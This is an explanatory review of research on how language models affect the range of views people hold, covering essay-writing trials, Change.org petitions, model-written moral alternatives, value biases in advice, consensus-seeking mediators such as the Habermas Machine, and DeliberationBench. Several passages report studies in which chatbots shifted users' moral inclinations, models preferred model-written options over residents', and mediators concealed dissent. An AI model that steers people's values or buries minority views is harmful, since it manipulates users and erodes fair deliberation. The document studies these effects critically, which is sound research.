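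### Does AI help make people more neutral?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that heavy AI use led to nearly 70% more neutral essays in a randomised trial. In the trial, 100 Americans wrote an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" 45 had no AI, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Abdulhai and colleagues then split the 55 by how they had used it, into 28 light users, who had the model write less than 40% of the text, if any, and 27 heavy users. GPT-4o was used to classify each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral.

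The exact figure is a 68.9% relative increase, meaning that the share of neutral essays among heavy users was 1.689 times the share in the control group. It doesn't mean that 70% of the essays were neutral or that 70% of the writers changed their minds, although the phrase "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays" in the paper's introduction is close to the latter. A rise from 20% to 34% or from 45% to 76% would give about the same figure. The reported test statistic suggests shares nearer the higher pair, but only if the test compared those shares directly.

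The comparison is also not randomised, because participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and would have written more neutral essays anyway. Only the comparison between all 55 people who had access and the 45 who didn't is randomised. The light users' essays resembled the control group's on a map of embeddings, while the heavy users' essays formed their own tight cluster. The model therefore probably changed the essays in some way, but the map does not measure stance.

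The question also matters, because "it depends" is a good answer to whether money leads to happiness but a less useful one to whether a town should build a shelter. At least one light user had already reached that answer about money in a draft before asking the model for comments. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

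A much larger experiment suggests, by contrast, that AI assistance makes writers seem less neutral. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used one of these inputs to write a new paragraph, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, usually lightly. Readers who did not know about the AI judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points.

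The two results are compatible because the participants gave the models different inputs. Everyone in the British experiment had stated a position, and the model argued for it more forcefully than they had. A user who asks only an open question gives the model no position to defend. A council that has decided on a shelter may therefore get an overconfident case for it, while an undecided council may get a list of considerations on both sides.

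AI help made writers seem more extreme on average, but also more alike. Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes that Röttger and colleagues measured. This is partly because weaker writing changed more. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. The ratings are readers' impressions, so two paragraphs could seem equally confident and still give different reasons. But a councillor who reads submissions partly to gauge how strongly people feel would learn less about that from AI-assisted ones.

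The distortion was about half as large when the model reworked a full paragraph as when it started from a bare rating or a list of reasons. This suggests that it is better to write first and ask for help afterwards, and to word the request carefully. Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. The paper reports large changes even for "minimal" edits, but that label is misleading because the prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. On one embedding measure, and without expert feedback in the prompt, this request moved the average essay by 0.35 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.24 with GPT-5 mini. A request to correct the grammar moved it by 0.04 and 0.05.

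Small edits can still change an argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. After Claude Haiku edited the grammar, the text read that America was not ready because the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion.

### Petitions before and after an AI tool

Petitions on Change.org provide evidence from people pursuing their own causes, rather than from experiment participants paid to write about questions someone else chose. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access eleven weeks before users in Australia did. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.5 million petitions to compare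 how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same period. If petitions would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, the difference is the effect of access to the tool.

Access to the AI tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, or 0.056 from a starting level of 0.240. The researchers estimated that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access. The median petition became about 54 words longer, and raters judged the writing better, but petitions were no more likely to attract a comment or reach ten signatures.

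This is good evidence that a shared tool made real political texts more alike, but weaker evidence that people asked for more similar things. The score averages over all petitions in a given week and country, whatever their subject, and users still supplied the cause. Much of the increase could come from longer texts in a common format. The verbs in petition titles hint that the requests changed too. "Stop" and "let" were among the most common before the tool, and "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent afterwards. Some of this is surely a more official style, but asking a council to stop a development is a different request from asking it to establish a review process.

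A model can also add arguments when it is asked to look for missing ones. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot joined online group discussions and brought up points nobody had made. In one of the two experiments, groups with a bot openly labelled as an AI moderator averaged 16.6 distinct arguments, about 8% more than groups without one. Participants noticed little difference and did not rate their discussions as more open to a wide range of views.

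## Can AI find moral options that people miss?

A bot that adds missing arguments is useful only if people miss some. Good evidence that they do comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make difficult choices systematically. The evidence predates language models and is mostly about objectives, the things a person wants to achieve through a decision.

### What people leave off their own lists

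The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people usually make decisions backwards, thinking of the obvious alternatives before asking what they want. Keeney (2021) still recommends defining the decision, then listing all the objectives, and only then creating alternatives. For example, a council that starts by asking "Should we build a night shelter?" has two alternatives, but if it starts with the objectives "nobody should sleep outdoors in January" and "people should be able to lock their own doors", it may also think of renting hotel rooms.

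This advice works only if people know their own objectives. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether business students do. The students first listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30 and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

| Average number of objectives | Choosing a business school (62 students) | Choosing a business school (70 executive students) | Choosing a summer internship (28 students) |
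|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missing from it | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three experiments, people had missed more than half of the objectives they called relevant, including many important ones. Among the executive students, 35% had left out the objective they ranked first a week later. The internship experiment is the most convincing because its participants were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. They rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had written down.

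Ticking a box is easier than remembering something, and a student may tick "is challenging" without ever choosing an internship on that basis. But participants didn't rate everything highly. Bond and colleagues included an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

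People also seem to miss alternatives. In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that people identified fewer than half of their alternatives for important personal decisions when the full set was not obvious.

Bond and colleagues also describe a real case from 1995, when Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software about what the company should try to achieve. The company had been assembled from about a dozen smaller ones. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, which they later agreed represented what the company wanted. On average, each had named only 14, or 36%. Nine executives mentioned sustaining growth, but only one mentioned being a good corporate citizen, even though Keeney had asked about the company's objectives for society.

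This is a strong case for getting help with a list, but not necessarily from a model. The combined list was long because the executives' own lists differed. The 12 lists averaged 14.17 objectives and together held 39, as many as 2.75 average-length lists with no overlap. If all 12 executives had started from the same model's answer, each might have named more than 14 objectives, but the company might still have ended up with fewer than 39. The objectives most at risk would be those that only one person raised, such as corporate citizenship. Similarly, most of the arguments that models missed in Kim and colleagues' study were each made by only one writer.

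The form of the help matters too. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, compared several ways of prompting people to list more objectives. Naming categories of objectives and challenging people to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing each produced longer lists of the same quality. Other approaches, including showing people sample objectives, helped less. Chatbots typically give samples, so a council might gain more by asking a model which groups of people a decision affects, and then writing its own objectives for each group, than by asking for a finished list.

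### Compromises and reframed alternatives

None of these experiments involved AI. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can come up with moral options. Their MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas, each with two original options. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, adapted 156 of them from film plots about human conflicts. The other 151 are situations that an AI system might face, for instance in a hospital or a school.

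The researchers added two alternatives to each dilemma, a compromise and a reframed alternative. The compromise keeps at least one central moral aim from each original option and states a concrete rule for trading off those aims. The reframed alternative changes the conflict itself by introducing a new moral principle, bringing in someone left out of the original options, or changing the time frame or the institution responsible. Both must be realistic and fit in about 25 words.

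Suppose a council has to decide whether to clear a homeless camp beside a school or leave it there. Clearing the camp once every resident has been offered a room is a compromise, because it addresses both the parents' concerns and the residents' need for somewhere to sleep, and sets out when each takes priority. Letting residents and parents run the site together under rules they agree on is a reframed alternative. It introduces the principle that the people affected should decide, which neither original option contains, though it depends on the parents taking part.

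People with graduate education wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas without AI, after half an hour of training. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones. Five people and 15 models then judged each dilemma by choosing the most appropriate of the four options. The table shows how often they chose one of the two added alternatives.

| Who chose | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
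|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Eight other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Six open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The figures for people are percentages of dilemmas, not of individual votes. In about 60% of dilemmas, the option that prevailed among the five judges was an added alternative. Two of the four options were added, so random choice would give 50%, and people favored the additions only moderately. They preferred the compromises, with human-written compromises prevailing in 34.8% of dilemmas and human-written reframed alternatives in 25.6%, compared with 25% each by chance.

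The models' choices depended far more on who had written the alternatives. They chose GPT-5's alternatives twice as often as people's. Models from other companies did much the same, so this was not just GPT-5 favouring its own work. The gap ranged from 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

The comparison is only descriptive, because people and GPT-5 wrote alternatives for different dilemmas. The human writers could skip dilemmas they found intractable, which may have left GPT-5 with a different mix. However, the human judges read the same two sets of dilemmas and showed almost no gap, so a difference between the sets would have to affect models but not people. With this many dilemmas, the true gap for people could be anywhere from about −9 to 13 points, which is still far from 41. Choi and colleagues say the result could be due to a style that models share and prefer.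 Testing this properly would require human and GPT-5 alternatives for the same dilemma.

If models do rate model-written options more highly, a council runs a risk when it uses models both to write options and to shortlist them. A clerk might collect 20 proposals from residents and ten from a chatbot, then ask another company's chatbot for a shortlist. The second chatbot could drop the residents' proposals, even if the councillors would have liked them as much as the first chatbot's.

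How often the models chose the added alternatives also depended on the prompt's wording. The standard prompt told them to consider whether an option was ethical, was feasible and helped resolve the conflict, and the last criterion favours compromises. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test on 12 models with neutral wording, every model chose the alternatives less often, and the average fell from 58% to 49%, about the rate expected by chance.

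### Better written, but not always more feasible

Choi and colleagues also had online raters compare alternatives for a sample of 100 of the same dilemmas. Raters saw alternatives from two sources at a time and chose the better one. The table shows how often raters chose each source's alternatives over those from the other three.

| | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
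| Compromise, overall | 29.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Compromise, feasibility | 33.3% | 49.8% | 57.3% | 59.5% |
| Reframed, overall | 23.7% | 67.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Reframed, feasibility | 43.0% | 43.8% | 59.3% | 33.8% |

Overall, the raters clearly preferred the models' alternatives, but the most popular ones were not the most practical. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 67.7% of comparisons overall but only 43.8% on feasibility, barely more than people's alternatives did. Qwen's were the least feasible, yet they still easily beat people's on overall preference. Evidently, a new perspective can impress readers who don't have to carry it out, even when it is less practical.

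Trained evaluators using checklists found a similar pattern. They gave GPT-5's compromises 88.5 out of 100 for trading off the two sides soundly, and people's compromises 57.8. The scores were much closer for staying within the situation's legal, practical and social limits, at 85.3 for GPT-5 and 80.0 for people. Philosophy specialists also rated the models' alternatives higher on deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical criteria.

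Some of the models' advantage probably comes from following instructions well, since the criteria closely match the definitions in their prompts. The human writers had learned the same definitions, but the target for their sessions was at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, or roughly eight minutes for each pair of alternatives. A council officer with a month to prepare a paper would be a tougher comparison.

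People preferred the models' alternatives in direct comparisons but did not choose GPT-5's more often when the original options were also available. This may be because someone can think that one compromise is better constructed than another and still not want a compromise. If so, a model's more polished proposals would improve the compromises on a council's list without winning over the councillors who hold firm views on either side.

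### Are the models' alternatives alike?

In Choi and colleagues' study, thirteen models wrote 4,264 alternatives for the 164 dilemmas that also had human-written ones. The paper reports how good these alternatives are and how often people and models choose them, but not how much they differ from one another, which the data could be used to test. It therefore shows that a model can give one council a respectable compromise, but not whether ten councils would get different compromises or the same one. The same one seems more likely, given how similar models' ideas and arguments are elsewhere.

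The study also doesn't show that the models found options people had missed. Each writer produced one compromise and one reframed alternative per dilemma, with no chance to list more. Several people working on the same dilemma might have come up with everything the models did.

The closest evidence is a breakdown of how often the reframed alternatives expressed each of 16 values, such as justice, care or privacy. For the dilemmas based on films, the effective number of values, calculated from the published shares, is 10.4 for the human writers and between 9.4 and 11.1 for six models. For the dilemmas about AI systems, it is 13.0 for the human writers and between 11.2 and 12.9 for the models. By this measure, the models drew on nearly as wide a range of values as people did.

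That is mildly encouraging, but it describes variety across dilemmas, and much of that variety comes from the dilemmas themselves. A model could give every user the same two answers, one about the camp and one about a hospital, and still score well because one answer concerns care and the other privacy.

### Do models favour the same values?

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. In one dilemma, the writer could move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability, and the researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad ones: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

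Three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then had to choose an option in each dilemma. Let $R_{ij}$ be the share of dilemmas between values $i$ and $j$ in which a model chose the option based on $i$. The overall score of a value is its average against the other three:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij}.$$

A score above 0.5 means the value usually wins. Benevolence and connection had the lowest score in all three models, significantly below each of the other values. Exploration and growth beat it in every forum, although for DeepSeek the difference in the men's forum could be due to chance. The models adapted somewhat to the context, giving more weight to security in the women's forum and to growth in the careers forum.

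Chen and colleagues see a risk that AI advice will push many people towards self-development and away from their relationships. The models do agree with each other, but without human choices for the same dilemmas, we can't tell whether that agreement is a bias. People who post about a friendship are often unhappy with it, and "connection" may mean staying close to someone who treats them badly. Sensible friends might also advise them to leave. The method also assumes that each option rests on one value, and it gives the models no way to suggest a third.

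That last restriction could matter a lot. In the film-based dilemmas of MoralAltDataset, freedom made up about 12% of the values behind GPT-5's choices when it had only the two original options, and under 5% when it could also choose a compromise or a reframed alternative. Freedom's share fell by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points in the seven models that Choi and colleagues show, but by only 0.8 points among people. A model's preference in a forced choice may therefore not hold when it has more options. Having more options also coincided with less weight on one value.

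*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) does have a human baseline. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, for example for refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school. Each dilemma had verdicts and reasons from an average of about 32 commenters. The researchers had a model rewrite the dilemmas so that other models would be less likely to recognise them, then asked ten models for as many verdicts as the commenters had given.

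The models agreed with the commenters when nearly all the commenters agreed with each other, but were often not split when the commenters were. Combining all ten models' answers gave the closest match, but the share of verdicts that approved of the behaviour still differed from the commenters' share by 22 percentage points on average, and by about 30 when the commenters were almost evenly divided.

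The models' reasons also concentrated on fewer values than people's did. Out of 60 values, the models' ten most common made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values appeared in both top tens, but they made up a far larger share of the models' mentions. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3%, compared with 5.5% among people.

These percentages probably exaggerate what the models leave out. Russo and colleagues also list the ten values that models neglected most, and even the top one, inclusivity, was only 41% more frequent in the human reasons. If that figure compares raw counts, it is consistent with the percentages only if the models mentioned values at least two and a half times as often overall as people did. The models would then be repeating common values much more than people do, while mentioning rare ones almost as often. Within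 single dilemmas, however, people's reasons were more varied than the models', and the difference was largest where people disagreed.

In one Reddit study, care and compassion made up 19% of the values in the models' reasons and only 8% in people's. In the other, by Chen and colleagues, options based on benevolence and connection lost most often. These findings can both be true, because a model can express a lot of sympathy and then advise someone to put themselves first. Autonomy does well in both studies, in the models' reasons in the first and as part of "exploration and growth" in the second.

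Models can reason from other values when users supply them. When Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values sampled to match how often people use each value on a given topic, the share of the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Most users don't have such a list, and people forget many of their own objectives when they try to write one.

### When a model changes the user's values

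A model could change the user's values as well as the list of options. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from deontology and the other from utilitarianism. Deontology holds that morality consists in following universal rules, such as never using force against innocent people, even when breaking a rule would do more good. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the camp example, a deontologist might refuse to drag anyone out of a tent, while a utilitarian would compare what the residents lose with what everyone else gains.

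Participants judged 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten, the harm does more good than bad, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten it does not, so both reject it. Suppose utilitarian reasoning determines a person's answer with probability $U$, and otherwise a rule against harm does so with probability $D$. The person then rejects the harm with probability $U + (1-U)D$ when the theories agree and $(1-U)D$ when they disagree. Subtracting the second from the first gives

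$$U = p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{disagree}}, \qquad D = \frac{p_{\text{disagree}}}{1-U}.$$

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms the theories agree on, and five of the ten they disagree on, has $U = 0.4$ and $D \approx 0.83$. The two inclinations are scored separately, so one can rise without the other falling.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, in about 49 exchanges per person, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The table shows the differences between the two groups in standard deviations.

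| Difference between the two groups | Before | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological inclination (higher with the deontological chatbot) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian inclination (higher with the utilitarian chatbot) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects. Right after the discussions, a random person from the deontological group would have a stronger deontological inclination than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time. Two weeks later, the figure was still about 65%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' principles. Memory could explain part of the lasting effect, though, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed.

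A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that used no chatbot. Relative to that group, the deontological chatbot raised participants' deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered their utilitarian inclination by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67 and left deontological inclination about the same.

Ordinary assistants probably have less influence than one that argues for the same moral theory through 20 dilemmas in a row. But a model that cites autonomy in a large share of its reasons also pushes people in a consistent direction. People may consult such a model for years, and nobody has measured the effect.

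A shift in values can narrow what people choose even when their lists of options get longer. Suppose ten towns each have three options for the camp. Five councils refuse to use force and choose voluntary rooms, while the other five want to house as many people as possible and choose a compulsory shelter. A model then adds five options to every list, for a total of eight, including a better voluntary scheme and a better compulsory one. If nobody's values change, five towns adopt each new scheme, and the effective number of adopted options stays at 2. But if talking to the model persuades three more councils to refuse force, eight towns adopt the voluntary scheme and two adopt the compulsory one, and the effective number falls to 1.6.

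The second experiment suggests which options would lose support. Participants also rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce and that they had not discussed with the chatbot. These included abortion freedom, firearm restrictions, the death penalty and government surveillance, so no political camp would like them all. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot changed support by changing people's moral inclinations. The rise in deontological inclination produced by the deontological chatbot went with a lower intention to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any of them.

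These estimates are less certain than the effects on the inclinations, because the researchers randomised the chatbot and not the inclination, and the conversations may have changed other things too. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people who worry more about breaking a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are, because actively supporting a new policy feels riskier than doing nothing. A council with this worry could receive eight new proposals from a model and be less willing than before to adopt any of them.

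## Does AI mediation keep minority views in group deliberation?

A language model can also help councillors with different values reach a joint decision, by collecting each one's views and drafting a text they might all accept. The best-known such system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground between people who disagree about politics. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. They collected the data in 2023 with versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still argue about the design.

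### How the Habermas Machine works

A group usually has five members, who never talk to each other. Each member spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft 16 possible group statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The system repeats this process to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves. They then privately write criticisms of the winner, and the system drafts and ranks revisions that take the criticisms into account. The members rank these revisions, then choose between the earlier winner and the top-ranked revision. One question takes about 15 minutes.

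The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If no draft does, the method uses the size of each majority to choose the winner. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote, which matters when one model has written all 16.

Suppose five councillors are discussing a homeless camp beside a school. Draft A would clear the camp once the town has offered every resident a room. Draft B would offer the rooms now and postpone the decision about clearing. Draft C would rule out clearing the camp by force. Three councillors rank the drafts A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. Draft A beats each of the others by three votes to two, although two councillors like it least. But if one of the first three councillors preferred B to A, draft B would beat each of the others by the same margin.

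The vote therefore gives a united majority its favourite draft. A minority can influence the result only through what the model writes and through majority members willing to compromise.

### Agreement is not the same as fewer options

A group can agree on a statement without reducing the number of options under discussion, though the two are easily confused. All five councillors might endorse the statement "No child should feel unsafe at school, and nobody should lose their bed" while still considering eight different measures. They could also be split three to two over the only measure left.

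Tessler and colleagues measured agreement. In one experiment, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each group as the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine received criticisms in this experiment. An experienced mediator who could ask members questions might have done better.

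The researchers also asked members before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". They measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as it would if one dissenter joined the majority in one of every five groups. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

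Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. Agreement did not change in 75 further groups whose members read and rated one another's paragraphs without a mediator. The effect also does not seem to require AI, because opinions converged similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

None of these measures counts the options a group considers. Members who all agree that taxes are too high may have five ideas about which tax to cut, or none.

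### How much weight did dissenters get?

To estimate how far the group statements reflected minority opinions, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place every text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then calculated how much weight each member's opinion must have had to put the group statement where it was. In simplified form, if the majority's opinions average $M$ on this line and the minority's average $m$, the position of the statement is

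$$s = (1-w)M + wm,$$

where $w$ is the weight of the minority. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority, and the minority's weight in the first statements was also 0.29. After the criticisms it rose to 0.36. With a majority at 0.8 and a minority at 0.2, the revision would move the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58.

This is reasonable evidence that the revised statements didn't just repeat the majority's position. It is weaker evidence that they kept the minority's reasons or proposals, because a vague statement can lie at the same point on the line as one that details both sides. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but no more likely to include the minority view. But they rated statements written without criticisms, so their ratings don't show what the revision adds.

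Members' own opinions moved somewhat more towards the majority than towards the minority. Among the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority in 20–26%. In two-thirds of all rounds, members said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. They may have been persuaded, or found the statement better written.

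Opinions can also converge across groups. Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, there was some evidence that opinions shifted in a common direction, though this did not always reduce the variety of opinions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, which made the assembly less divided, but support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, which left it more evenly split. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts, but every group had the same mediator, so the assembly can't show what would have happened with different ones.

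### Summaries of a thousand opinions

A council that pastes residents' letters into an ordinary chatbot lacks the Habermas Machine's model trained to predict what each resident would accept, and the residents probably won't get to criticise the draft. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests a situation closer to this one, in which 18 language models summarised Americans' opinions on public questions.

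The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two of the questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions whose writers thought they were in the minority scored lower with every summarising model, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. A gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the human raters' five-point scale. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002.

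Some of these people thought they were in the minority but weren't. Their opinions often resembled other people's but were more hesitant, which may have made them easier to overlook. So the researchers also used embeddings to find opinions with unusual content, such as the view that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. These also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Of all the minority opinions identified by either method, fewer than 10% were identified by both, so a council that checks its summary only with residents who feel unheard could miss many of the unusual ideas.

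These scores measure whether a person's opinion is still recognisable in the summary, which is close to coverage. They do not measure whether people would agree with the summary or how many distinct proposals it contains. The scoring model is also imperfect, as its scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48. Still, the results suggest that ordinary summaries do not give minorities the extra weight that the Habermas Machine does.

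### DeliberationBench

Changes of opinion after a discussion are not necessarily harmful, since people may have learned something. But it is hard to find a standard for good changes that people on both sides of an issue can accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, as its standard. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

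Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four such polls, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. They assigned each of 4,088 Americans one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel. The conversations were private, so the experiment tested AI as a discussion partner, not as a mediator between people.

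Proposals that gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain support after the conversations with models. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and the chatbot proposals, but there was no such association among the people who discussed travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

The standard is defensible because it concerns how people change their minds, not which policy they end up supporting. Two people who disagree about carbon taxes can still agree that hearing from other citizens and rival experts is a fair way to form a view. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone must choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and that a model could sometimes inform people better than a poll does. They also warn that a model might change opinions in much the same way as the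 polls but persuade people by different means.

But a match with the polls gives almost no information about how varied opinions are, because the main comparison uses averages. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. One discussion might change their ratings to 3, 5, 7 and 9, while a different discussion might change them all to 6. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but the disagreement disappears only in the second.

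Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.10 to 0.11 points after conversations with the models but fell by 0.13 in the polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank in the polls but not after the conversations. The researchers suggest that people may have heard what they wanted to hear more often from the models than they would have from fellow citizens. However, the increase in spread was not significantly larger than among the people who talked about travel, so the conversations may have had little effect on it.

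Even a real increase in spread would not mean there were more options. Participants rated proposals that other people had written, so they could become more divided over a proposal without anyone suggesting an alternative.

The six models had similar effects on opinions, so consulting a different model might not expose people to different influences. But the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

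### Seeking common ground or adding missing views

If everyone in a small group already leans the same way, a mediator that looks for common ground will find plenty of it. Discussion among like-minded people can push them further in the direction they already favoured, which is known as group polarisation. One explanation is that they mostly hear arguments for their own side, and another is that they want to fit in.

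*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2026) compared two AI facilitators in online discussions of Dutch climate policy. The "supportive AI" summarised what the group agreed and disagreed on and suggested a compromise. The "deliberative AI" looked for a kind of person whose views were missing from the discussion, choosing from profiles the researchers had built from a national survey of more than 12,000 people. It then showed the group a card describing this person and added arguments from their perspective, supported by documents the researchers had collected.

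The participants were 16 master's students in four groups. Each group had one 15-minute discussion with each facilitator, one about requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy-efficient and the other about expanding wind power in the North Sea. Every two and a half minutes the chat paused and the AI posted a message.

With supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they initially leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy. With deliberative AI, most groups became more moderate. Participants also rated deliberative AI higher for bringing in new arguments and prompting them to reconsider (5.17 against 3.98), and for making it easier to depart from the dominant view (4.50 against 3.86). They rated supportive AI better at identifying common ground.

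The study had four groups, so one unusual discussion could change the result, and the groups' average starting opinions differed between the two conditions. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive. They measured how extreme participants' attitudes were and asked about their experience, but did not count the options or arguments in the discussions. They also did not ask the groups to agree on a statement or make a decision.

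Variety can shrink when members' views become more moderate. If one member strongly supports wind farms, another strongly opposes them and both become neutral, the group is less extreme but its members are more alike. Deliberative AI could increase variety mainly by adding views from outside the group. A larger experiment could test whether those views lead to additional proposals.

### Can optimising for agreement erase dissent?

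Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine overemphasises agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions in private. In an ordinary meeting, a councillor who opposes clearing the camp can ask the others what will happen to residents who refuse a room. With the machine, she can criticise the draft, but nobody has to answer her. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement an AI consensus generator produces, and whether it is morally inclusive.

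The way the system selects statements supports this objection to some extent. A draft that takes no position on force may rank higher than one stating that two councillors oppose force, because fewer people dislike it. Each member could sincerely endorse the result, and a reader would never learn that they disagreed about the main question. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts between values should be visible in deliberation. A model that can produce many different answers may still hide the conflict in a particular conversation.

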